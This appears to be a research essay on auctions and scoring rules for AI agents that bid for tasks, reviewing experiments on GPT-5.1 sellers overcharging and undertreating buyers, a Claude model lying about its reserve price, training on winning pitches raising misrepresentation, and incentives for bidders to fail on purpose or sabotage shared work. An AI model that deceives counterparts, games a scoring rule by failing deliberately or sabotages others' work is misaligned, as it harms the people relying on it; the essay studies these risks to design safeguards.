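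Erlei and Meub then added rules that might protect buyers. Under verifiability, sellers can charge only for the treatment they provide. Buyers can then infer a seller's intentions from its prices, because a seller will favor whichever treatment has the larger margin. GPT-5.1 buyers didn't make this inference. They all bought from sellers that charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the full one, for profits of 2 and 1, and all avoided sellers that charged 5 and 9, for a profit of 3 on either. The avoided sellers planned to cheat too, so avoiding them didn't hurt the buyers.

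Liability brought every buyer into the market. However, the rules of the game forced sellers to provide the full treatment for large problems, so sellers never had to weigh a fine against the gain from cheating. This result therefore doesn't show that fines deter GPT-5.1. Sellers still overcharged, which the liability rule allowed.

Repeating the market for 16 rounds brought in the missing buyers but did not stop the cheating. Sellers cut their prices, and in the basic market with self-interested sellers, almost every buyer was taking part by round 4. The table compares these repeated markets with an earlier human experiment of nearly the same design. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment for a large problem. Efficiency is the share of the possible gain from trade that the market achieved, and the figures are for markets with anonymous sellers.

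| Sellers | Undertreatment, anonymous sellers | Undertreatment, identifiable sellers | Efficiency, basic market | Efficiency, verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% | 47% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 89% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 87% | 95% |

Letting buyers recognise individual sellers did little to stop the cheating, because buyers kept returning once prices were low enough. In the basic market with self-interested, identifiable sellers, the buyers together earned 55 over the 16 rounds, compared with the 102 they would have earned by staying out. Verifiability more than doubled efficiency among people but lowered it in three of the four GPT-5.1 markets.

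One sentence in the sellers' instructions had a much larger effect than reputation or verifiability. Sellers told to care only about fairness almost never undertreated anyone. Sellers told to maximise the joint payoff were nearly as honest, but in the basic market they set prices so low that they lost money. GPT-5.1 pursued whatever objective its prompt contained, even at a loss, and in a task auction the operator writes that prompt.

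### Training on what wins

Models can misstate their position without being trained to. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) records a negotiation over a loaf of bread in which Claude Opus 4.7 lied outright about the worst price it would accept. One example doesn't show how common such lies are, but training models on results could make them more common if lying helps models win.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales version, a model wrote competing pitches for 1,024 electronics products, and GPT-4o-mini, playing the customers, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. A second method also trained it to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked pitches for new products against the product descriptions. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

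For Qwen, the share of pitches containing misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% with the first method and 1.3% with the second. For Llama, it rose from 2.3% to 2.4% and 2.6%, respectively. The relative increases range from 6% to 57%, but all are well under one percentage point. Misrepresentation also rose more for Qwen than for Llama, even though Llama's win rate against its untrained version rose by about 6 percentage points and Qwen's by about half a point at most. The sales experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the false claims won customers over.

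Some effects were larger in the other two settings, election campaigns and social media. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with the second training method, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, which is fairly consistent, but the results come from two small models and mostly from simulated audiences. In the one test with people, participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons.

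El and Zou's models earned their reward by persuading the audience, and nobody checked whether the product matched the pitch. An operator that trains a bidder on the number of auctions it wins would create the same incentive. If the operator trained the bidder on outcome-based payments instead, a false promise should lower the reward whenever the verifier caught the failure. El and Zou didn't test this kind of training.

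### What operators tell their own agents

Erlei and Meub's results suggest that an operator facing fines could change its agent's behavior immediately by rewriting the prompt. But an operator can also respond by giving its agent false information, and Dube worked out when this benefits the operator.

The operator describes its situation to the agent, which turns the description into a bid. By changing the description, the operator can obtain any bid that some description would produce, but no others. Dube defines the agent's within-range regret as:

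Within-range regret = expected payoff of the best bid the operator could obtain − expected payoff of the bid that follows an honest description

This is also the most that the operator can gain by misinforming the agent. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when the agent already makes the best bid within its reach. For example, if an agent always bids the value its operator states, the operator should state the true value in a second-price auction but understate it in a first-price auction.

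The result has an awkward consequence for limits on agents, such as bid caps and safety rules. If a limit moves the agent's bid away from the best one, but a different description would still produce the best bid, the operator gains by giving that description instead. To leave the operator with a reason to be honest, such a limit must also ensure that no other description produces the best bid.

Dube demonstrated this by adding a soft cap to the first-price auction. The cap left bids up to 40 unchanged and counted only 40% of any amount above that. A model told that the value is 200 correctly bids 100, but the cap reduces this to 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 64. For the bid to be 100 after the cap, the operator would have to state a value of 380. Operators could gain by misreporting the value to each of the 25 models, and for the 17 that calculated perfectly, the best lie overstated the value by 76% on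 average.

Other designs removed the incentive to lie. When Dube offered five models a menu of allowed bids that included the best one, four chose it, so their operators had nothing to gain from lying. A hard cap at 40 also made honesty optimal, but only because it kept the models from making the best bid. Explaining the soft cap's formula to the models worked less well, since only two of the five adjusted for it more or less correctly.

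Dube imposed the cap, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of any model's safety training. The logic could still apply to task auctions. If a developer trained a model to lower all its stated success probabilities, an operator could compensate by telling the model that it had better tools than it did. The exaggeration would then come from the operator, and the agent's reasoning would look sincere.

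### Truthful rules with imperfect bidders

Bidders may not find the best strategy even when honesty is proven to be the best one. Suppose bidder 3 treats the outcome-based auction like a first-price one and adds a margin of 20 to its cost of 60. Its declared net value falls to 0.9 × 210 − 80 = 109, below bidder 2's 110. Bidder 3 loses a task on which it would have made 19 on average, and the expected net value of the work falls from 129 to 110. The operator's instructions can cause similar errors. When Zhu and colleagues told their older models to be risk-averse, the average error in second-price bids rose from 3.20 to 4.71, although the best bid in that auction doesn't depend on attitudes to risk.

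A principal can look for such errors by testing models on the exact wording of its rules, which is more informative than asking them to explain their bids. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the average error fell to 1.95 when the models were told that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not the price. Their written plans showed no more understanding than before.

A model that bids much the same way under every payment rule may also fail to exploit a bad one. For example, it might not claim certainty under the flawed formula that pays a winner more for stating a higher probability. But working out that claiming certainty pays more takes less calculation than finding the best first-price bid, which most of Dube's models did without error.

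GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 bid their full value when Zhu and colleagues used the standard second-price rules and half their value in Dube's first-price auction. This suggests that they calculated which bid paid best rather than bidding honestly by habit. Their truthful bids under rules that reward honesty are therefore weak evidence that they would bid truthfully under rules that don't. A principal's flawed auction may work well with today's bidders, but they could start exploiting it as soon as an operator upgrades the model.

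## Proper scoring rules for bidders' forecasts

The outcome-based auction selects the right bidder but doesn't necessarily reveal its true chance of success, which the principal often wants to know. The principal might let a bidder with a 0.95 chance of success work without a backup, but line one up for a bidder with a 0.6 chance. A proper scoring rule pays a bidder for the accuracy of the probability it states, so even a small exaggeration lowers its expected pay. Bidders are harder to score than outside forecasters because their forecasts help decide who gets the work and the winner can influence whether its forecast comes true.

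### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

Let p be the bidder's real belief about its chance of success, r the probability it reports, and x the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A scoring rule is any formula that turns r and x into a payment. It is proper if reporting r = p maximizes the bidder's expected payment, whatever p is, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) notes that always paying $5 is proper but gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate.

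Some natural scoring formulas aren't proper. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of paying a forecaster the probability it assigned to whatever happened. A bidder that believes an event has a 0.6 chance of happening would expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from an honest report and 0.6 from claiming the event is certain.

The quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, subtracts the squared error instead:

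Score = 1 − (x − r)²

To prove that it is strictly proper, weight the two possible scores by their probabilities and rearrange:

Expected score = 1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Under the quadratic scoring rule, a bidder that reports r when its true probability is p expects a score of 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = p. A bidder with a true probability of 0.6 expects 0.76 if it reports honestly and 0.67 if it reports 0.9. Reporting 0.65 lowers its expected score by only 0.0025, so a bidder with any other reason to prefer a higher number will exaggerate slightly.

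The middle term, p(1 − p), gives a higher score to bidders that know more about which tasks they will complete. A bidder that reports 0.6 for every task and succeeds on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.76. A bidder with the same success rate that knows in advance which tasks it will complete would average 1. The quadratic score therefore measures both calibration and discrimination.

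If a bidder reports a success probability of r, the logarithmic rule pays ln r after a success and ln(1 − r) after a failure. A bidder who believes the probability is p has an expected score of p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The slope of this score, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p, so an honest report maximizes it. The logarithmic rule punishes confident mistakes much more than the quadratic rule, whose scores always stay between 0 and 1. Failing costs 2.3 after a report of 0.9, 4.6 after a report of 0.99, and an infinite amount after a report of 1. A principal cannot collect an infinite fine, so it would have to forbid reports close to 0 or 1.

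### How an auction scores forecasts

The outcome-based auction contains a quadratic scoring rule. Suppose the task is worth 1 and costs nothing to attempt. A bidder wins if its report r is above t, the highest probability that any rival reports. The payment rule from Porter and colleagues then gives the winner x − t, where x is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Now suppose the bidder doesn't know t, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For a given outcome, its average payment is the sum of x − t over all the thresholds that its report beats:

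Average payment = ∫₀ʳ (x − t) dt = xr − r²/2

Since x is 1 with probability p, the bidder expects pr − r²/2, which is highest at r = p. The connection to the quadratic rule follows from the fact that x² = x when x is 0 or 1:

1 − (x − r)² = (1 − x) + 2(xr − r²/2)

The quadratic score is twice the auction payment plus 1 − x. The 1 − x term doesn't depend on the report, so both formulas give the same incentive to report honestly. But it also pays the bidder for failing, which is a problem when the bidder controls the outcome.

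Uncertainty about the rival makes honesty strictly best. Against a rival known to report 0.4, a bidder whose true forecast is 0.6 wins with a report of 0.6 or 0.9 and receives the same payment. If the rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a report of 0.9 also wins when the rival reports between 0.6 and 0.9, where the bidder expects to lose money. Its average payoff falls from 0.18 to 0.135. A principal can create the same uncertainty by drawing a random threshold that the bidder's report must beat. Experimental economists use this technique, known as BDM for probabilities, to measure people's beliefs, and *ExpEcon Methods* (Healy, 2026) lists it alongside the quadratic and logarithmic rules.

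Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, treat auctions and scoring rules as cases of one geometric fact. Plotted against p, the honest bidder's expected payoff, p²/2, is a curve that bends upward. Each fixed report r gives a straight line, pr − r²/2, which touches the curve at p = r and lies below it everywhere else, so a bidder that misreports has a lower expected payoff. Any curve that bends upward in this way gives a strictly proper rule.

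### Scoring only the winner

In an auction, the principal sees only the winner's outcome, so it can score only the winner's forecast. Paying the winner its quadratic score and the losers nothing removes the incentive to be honest. Suppose the 0.6 bidder faces a rival that reports 0.7. If the 0.6 bidder reports honestly, it loses and earns nothing. If it reports 0.9, it wins and earns 0.67 on average, and a report just above 0.7 would earn it almost 0.75. The rival can reason the same way. Neither has a reason to stop raising its report, because even a claim of certainty earns the 0.6 bidder 0.6 on average if it wins. Every bidder ends up claiming certainty, as in the auction with a fixed fee.

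Quadratic scores are never negative, so a bidder always does better by winning than by losing. Under the outcome-based rule, a bidder that expects a project to yield 0.6 would effectively pay 0.7 for it and lose 0.1 on average.

Rewarding only the best forecaster has a similar effect. Krause and colleagues (2021) study forecasting competitions with a single prize and point out that forecasters can often raise their chance of winning by reporting more extreme beliefs. Suppose a principal promises its next contract to the bidder with the highest quadratic score, and a rival has already scored 0.9. A bidder that believes it has a 60% chance of success would score at most 0.84 by reporting 0.6, and would certainly lose. If it reports 0.9 instead, it scores 0.99 when it succeeds, which gives it a 60% chance of the contract.

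The same problem arises whenever a principal asks for forecasts about several options, picks one, and never learns how the others would have turned out. Robin Hanson proposed decision markets for such choices in 1999. Forecasters update a public forecast for each option, the principal takes the option with the best forecast, and only forecasts about that option are scored. Each forecaster earns the amount by which it improved on the previous forecast's score. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that forecasters can earn more under these rules by misreporting what they believe.

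Chen, Kash and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If it says so, the company chooses wind, so the solar forecast is never scored and the forecaster earns nothing. If it also claims that wind has no chance at all, the company chooses solar and the forecaster earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast. The company ends up with the worse investment because the forecaster lied about wind, and that lie is never tested because the company didn't choose wind.

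Their remedy is to give every option some chance of selection and divide the score by that chance. Suppose the principal gives the task to the highest-reporting bidder 95% of the time and to the other bidder 5% of the time. When the other bidder gets the task, the principal multiplies its score by 20. The 0.6 bidder then expects 0.05 × 20 × 0.76 = 0.76 if it is honest and comes second. If it reports 0.9 to come first, it expects 0.67. Winning no longer has value in itself, so the incentive to be honest returns.

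Chen, Kash and colleagues also prove that a decision market can't provide strict incentives for accuracy without some such randomness. If an option has no chance of selection, two forecasters that disagree only about that option face the same expected scores, so the same report is best for both. The chance can be as small as the principal likes, but the multiplier grows as the chance shrinks, so at 1% the principal would have to pay 100 times the normal score. A company with thousands of small tasks can probably accept this, and might welcome the data on bidders it rarely uses. For a single important task, the principal would have to commit to a small chance of hiring a bidder it believes is worse, and actually hire that bidder if it is selected.

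In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study the case where an expert recommends an action and forecasts its result, and the principal always takes the best option. Applying the quadratic rule to that forecast would favor predictable actions over good ones. An option that is certain to fail scores 1, while one with a 0.6 chance of success scores 0.76 on average.

They prove that every proper rule for this setting amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. In the simplest case, each share pays the project's result x, and its price rises with the number of shares the expert already owns. If the price of the r-th share is r, buying r shares costs r²/2 in total, so the expert's payoff is xr − r²/2. The expert buys until the price reaches its estimate of x, so the size of its purchase reveals that estimate. Owning shares also makes the expert want the principal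 to choose the best option. This payoff has the same formula as the average auction payment, but here one expert advises on every option, whereas in the auction each bidder forecasts only its own result.

The principal can learn only the recommended action and its expected value this way. For a task that either succeeds or fails, the expected value is enough to work out the success probability. If the principal also wants to know how likely the work is to run late, paying for that forecast would again reward bidders for recommending options that are easy to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) offers a partial solution for cases where the principal knows that the best option beats the next by at least some amount Δ. The principal can then pay mainly for the result and add a proper score for the other details, as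 long as the addition is too small to outweigh Δ.

The principal can also make forecasters compete. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), each forecaster receives its own score minus its competitors' scores, and the principal takes the option that received the most optimistic forecast. Gains and losses cancel out, so equally informed forecasters have nothing to gain by steering the principal toward a predictable option. This suits outside experts assessing the same bidders better than bidders assessing themselves, since a bidder may know things about its own tools that others don't.

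All these rules assume that the payment is the forecaster's only stake in the decision. A bidder might also want to win to build its reputation or collect data. If winning is worth an extra 0.2 to the 0.6 bidder, it would gain 0.1 on average by outbidding the 0.7 rival, even under the outcome-based rule. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies payments that cancel out such interests, which here would mean charging the winner 0.2. The principal can do this exactly only if it knows the size of the interest. For cases where it knows only a range, Boutilier derives limits on how far the expert will misreport and how much the principal can lose as a result.

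### Bidders that control the outcome

Unlike a weather forecaster, a bidder can influence the outcome it forecasts, because it can fail on purpose. Under the quadratic rule, a bidder with a 0.6 chance of success expects a score of 0.76 if it reports honestly and does its best. If it reports 0 and deliberately fails, it scores 1 and avoids the work.

A bonus for success removes this temptation. Suppose the principal adds b to the score if the task succeeds. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so r = p remains the best report for a bidder that tries. Such a bidder expects

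1 − p(1 − p) + bp

which is more than 1 when b is above 1 − p. The 0.6 bidder therefore needs a bonus of more than 0.4. If attempting the task costs the bidder c, the bonus must exceed 1 − p + c/p. With c = 0.3, for example, the 0.6 bidder needs more than 0.9.

The principal doesn't know p in advance, so it should compare the bidder's payoffs for success and failure once the report r is fixed. Success pays 1 − (1 − r)² + b, where b is the success bonus, and failure pays 1 − r², a difference of 2r − 1 + b. Without a bonus, a bidder that reported less than 0.5 earns more by failing. For example, a bidder might honestly report 0.3, discover that the task is easier than it looked, and earn 0.4 less by completing it than by failing. With b = 1, the difference is 2r, so success pays at least as much as failure whatever the bidder reported.

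A bonus of 1 also cancels the 1 − x term that separated the quadratic score from the auction payment, leaving 2xr − r² plus a constant. Under this formula, a bidder that reported a low probability still has only a small stake in success, whereas the winner of an outcome-based auction always has the task's full value at stake.

Other agents may be able to interfere with the work too. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a company's internal prediction market on a product's release may encourage sabotage. They describe all the proper scoring rules that avoid rewarding actions against the principal's interests. With n participants, this protection can cost the principal on the order of n times as much as an unprotected mechanism in the worst case. Suppose ten agents share a codebase and all forecast whether the next release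 will work. Giving one of them a bonus for success doesn't deter the other nine from sabotage, so each needs its own stake in the release. It may be cheaper to buy forecasts only from agents that can't affect the work.

For the same reason, Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that no expert should be able to profit from the project's failure. In stock-market terms, the principal shouldn't allow short selling. This rules out paying a losing bidder to bet against the winner, even though the loser may be well placed to judge the winner's claims.

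The principal can also spoil a forecast by acting on it. Suppose it assigns a human reviewer whenever a bidder reports less than 0.7, and the reviewer raises this bidder's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. No report can then be accurate, because a report below 0.7 makes the true probability 0.9 and any other report leaves it at 0.6. The expected quadratic score is highest for a report just below 0.7, even though the true probability is then 0.9. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that influence their own outcomes and warn that forecasters may try to bring about results that are easier to predict. The principal could ask for one forecast with the reviewer and another without, but it would observe only one of the two cases, which brings back the selection problem.

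### The cost of a good forecast

So far the bidder has known its probability of success, but in practice it may have to use computation to estimate it, by reading the code, trying a few approaches or running tests. Suppose the bidder with a 0.6 chance of success can find out before bidding whether a task is easy for it, with a 0.9 chance of success, or hard, with a 0.3 chance, and that both are equally likely. Its expected quadratic score rises from 0.76 to (0.91 + 0.79)/2 = 0.85. The gain of 0.09 equals the average squared change in its forecast from investigating.

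If the principal pays 100 credits per point of score, the investigation is worth 9 credits to the bidder. If it costs 20, the bidder will skip it and honestly report 0.6. The principal would have to pay at least 222 credits per point to make the investigation worthwhile. It can recover some of that money by charging a flat fee, which doesn't change the incentives. The shape of the scoring rule also affects how much effort bidders put into their forecasts. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) compares proper rules by how strongly they encourage forecasters to refine their estimates. Its example is predicting which of two advertisements people will click, where a forecaster can say 50% without any effort or poll their household first.

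Outcome-based auctions give bidders some incentive to investigate, but how much depends on the competition. Suppose a task is worth 210 and costs nothing to attempt, and a rival has a 0.7 chance of success. Without investigating, the 0.6 bidder loses and earns nothing. If it investigates, it wins the easy half of the tasks and gains 0.2 × 210 = 42 on each, so investigating is worth 21 on average. Against a rival with a 0.95 chance of success, investigating is worth nothing. With many bidders, most of the money spent on investigation is also wasted for the principal, since only one bidder gets the work.

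The principal could instead buy a forecast from an outside forecaster. *Mechanism Design for the Truthful Elicitation of Costly Probabilistic Estimates* (Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues, 2011) presents a two-stage mechanism for buying an estimate of a set minimum precision, for example of the quality of an expected service. The first stage finds the forecaster that can produce the estimate at the lowest cost, and the second pays that forecaster according to a strictly proper scoring rule. The 2008 version used a second-price auction for the first stage. An outside forecaster doesn't gain from the bidder's success, but it may lack the bidder's private knowledge of its own tools and instructions.

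### Training models on their scores

A scoring rule can also be used to train a model, which then doesn't have to understand the rule or care about payment. Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes high-reward behavior more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

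Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence r after each answer and trained it on a different reward:

Reward = x − (x − r)²

This score equals twice the average auction payment and, apart from a constant, is the quadratic score plus a bonus of 1 for success. If an answer has probability p of being correct, a model that states its true confidence has an expected score of p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating the actual probability that it is correct.

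The bonus matters as much here as it does for bidders. Damani and colleagues warn that training on calibration alone can teach a model to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. They also show that the logarithmic rule doesn't work as a replacement. With a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, an honest model with a 0.6 chance of being right would expect 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 under the logarithmic rule, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would earn 0.

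They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares the untrained model with three alternatives on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions about trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after grouping answers by confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

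| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Discrimination, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets | Discrimination, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
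| Correctness and quadratic score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Prompting the correctness-only model to think about its uncertainty only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the quadratic score had an error of 0.09 even when Damani and colleagues told it to skip that reasoning. Answers averaged 249 tokens with the reasoning and 113 without it.

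Discrimination improved much less than calibration. The trained model's average squared error on HotpotQA was 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 62.1% confidence would have been perfectly calibrated, with an error of about 0.235. So most of the improvement from the correctness-only model's 0.37 came from lowering confidence overall rather than from telling good answers from bad ones. A principal with good records could correct the overall confidence level itself, but to choose a bidder for a particular task, it needs forecasts that distinguish good answers from bad ones.

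The results on mathematics were similar. Training on 15,000 problems reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost the same accuracy as correctness-only training. Adding a stage of training on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty lowered the error to 0.08, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains on the same combination of correctness and quadratic score, and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

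Calibration only partly carried over to new kinds of questions. The remaining error of 0.21 would be enough to change the winner of many auctions, and Damani and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Their model also answered questions one at a time, without rivals, and received a score for every answer. If an operator later trained it on profits from auctions that score only the winner, it could learn to exaggerate again.

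## Bidders that misjudge their own abilities

Training a model on a quadratic score can improve its forecasts because training changes the model. Paying a bidder by the same formula changes only what it reports, so its bid will still include any sincere mistake about its abilities. Payments can make it worthwhile to investigate a task before bidding, but a bidder that already feels sure sees little reason to do so.

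Auction theory for AI agents usually assumes that bidders know their own abilities. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which agents bid for the right to answer a prompt and then earn a reward for quality. Earlier work had shown that such auctions preserve at least 63% of the best achievable value when agents bid strategically. The paper proves a higher guarantee for markets in which several bidders are nearly as good as the best one. Its proofs assume that each bidder can estimate its own expected reward and cost and never bids more than the work is worth to it, but an overconfident bidder violates both assumptions.

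### Calibration, discrimination and the winner's curse

Suppose four bidders each complete 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and half of all tasks are easy. Each bidder therefore succeeds half the time, but they describe their abilities differently. The table shows discrimination, measured as before, with ties counting as half.

| Bidder | Claim on easy tasks | Claim on hard tasks | Calibrated | Discrimination |
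|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.8 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.75 | No | 0.8 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | No | 0.5 |

A principal with good records can correct C's claims by reading 0.95 as 0.8 and 0.75 as 0.2, which makes C as useful as B. It can also read D's 0.9 as 0.5, but that only makes D as useful as A, whose claims don't help the principal decide which tasks to assign to it.

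Competition makes errors worse because the auction selects the most optimistic bidder. Suppose five bidders each have a 0.6 chance of completing a task that is worth 210 and costs nothing to attempt. Each independently believes its chance is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, with equal probability. These beliefs are right on average, but the highest of the five averages 0.77. Under the outcome-based rule, the winner in effect pays 210 times the second-highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.70, so the winner loses an average of about 21 per task. A sixth bidder that correctly believes its chance is 0.7 would lose the auction whenever any of the others believes 0.8, which happens 87% of the time.

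This is a form of the winner's curse that GPT-4 bidders suffered when they misjudged the value of a prize, except that here the bidders misjudge their own abilities. A bidder that correctly accounted for the noise in its estimates would report 0.6 every time, but it may also misjudge how noisy they are.

### Six models forecast their own work

Fradkin and Krishnan ran the live auction as part of a study of whether models know enough about themselves to bid. For the main test, they used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check each fix. Each model read the problem and the commands that would check its work, then estimated its chance of completing the task in one attempt and the number of tokens it would need. Fradkin and Krishnan compared these forecasts with the results of runs in which the models could use a command line, run tests and revise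 their code.

In the table, skill compares a model's squared error with that of a forecaster that always states the model's overall pass rate. A negative number means the model did worse than this forecaster. The last column comes from a simulated auction.

| Model | Average stated chance | Pass rate | Skill | Estimated tokens | Actual tokens | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | +0.060 | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
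| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | −0.111 | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | −0.195 | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | −0.111 | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | +0.018 | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | −0.305 | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models' pass rates differ by about 5 percentage points, but their stated chances of passing differ by more than 30. Only the two Claude models beat the simple forecaster, and they did so narrowly. All six models underestimated their token use. Fradkin and Krishnan's essay *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)* puts the median estimate at about a fifth of actual use, and at about a fiftieth for Gemini. Some of these errors may come from the wording of the question. A model that took "one attempt" to mean writing a single patch, with no tests or revisions,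 would expect to use fewer tokens and to fail more often.

In the simulated auction, each model faced a random reserve price between $0 and $1 instead of rival bidders. It won if its bid was below the reserve price, which it then received if it succeeded. If it failed, it paid a $2 penalty. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated each bid from the model's own forecasts:

Bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

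where p is the stated chance of success. This is the price at which the model would expect to break even. Even with free tokens, the bid is above $1 whenever p is below two-thirds, so a model that states less than that can never win. GPT-5.2 averaged 63.2%, which explains why it almost never won, even though it had the same pass rate as Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5.

Gemini's overconfidence was profitable here. It made $0.303 per task, more than any other model, though less than the $0.353 it predicted. GPT-5.2 made $0.006 per task, but would have made $0.385 if it had predicted perfectly which tasks it could solve. The models could do most of these tasks, so turning down tasks they could do cost them more than taking on tasks they couldn't. On harder tasks, the same overconfidence would lose money. A bidder that succeeds 22% of the time would lose at least $1.34 on average for each auction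 it won, even at the highest reserve price.

### A bidder's own record as advice

Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a short card summarizing its results on the other tasks. For one task, Claude Opus 4.5's card showed that it had passed 81.5% of 92 other tasks while predicting 76.6%, and that it typically used 2.4 times as many tokens as it expected. The card also showed that it had passed 85.7% of 21 tasks from the same software project while predicting 68.0%.

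The cards raised the models' average stated chance of success from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to their actual success rate of 79.0%. Calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062. Average skill rose from −0.107 to −0.022, which is still slightly worse than a forecaster that repeats each model's pass rate. In the simulated auction, Gemini won less often and the OpenAI models won more, and average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. The cards gave every model little information about the particular task.

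The live auction gave a similar picture, as far as its 50 tasks can show anything. Fradkin and Krishnan compared several ways of assigning the work, with the same limits on time and attempts:

| Assignment | Tasks completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Auction among six models | 29 |
| The same auction, run again | 23 |
| Auction in which each model sees its own record | 28 |
| GPT-5.2-pro assigns tasks to the six models | 27 |
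| GPT-5.2 does everything | 24 |

A central router, a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, beat the rerun of the auction by four tasks. But the two runs of the same auction differed by six tasks, and Fradkin and Krishnan warn that random variation is as large as the differences they are trying to measure. They attribute much of the drop in the second run to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won often and performed poorly. They tentatively conclude that having several different models helped more than the auction did.

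The tools available to the winner mattered more than either. GPT-5.2 completed 37 of the same tasks when it could run tests and revise its work. Under those conditions, perfect assignment among all six models would have completed 42, so perfect bidding could have added only five tasks.

### Contracts where failure is costly

A model might bid badly because it misjudges its abilities or because it ignores the cost of failure. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) separated these causes in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by offering models contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and decided whether to accept.

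The experiment used 512 sequences of nine contracts, and each model could see its earlier results as it went through a sequence. The tested models could all solve half of the tasks and all failed the other half. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract. The models had instructions to maximise profit and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

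All the models remained overconfident after nine contracts, but some still learned to make money. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned close to nothing. Sonnet 3.5 could already tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones to some extent. It didn't get better at this, but it began to turn down the contracts it had rated lower.

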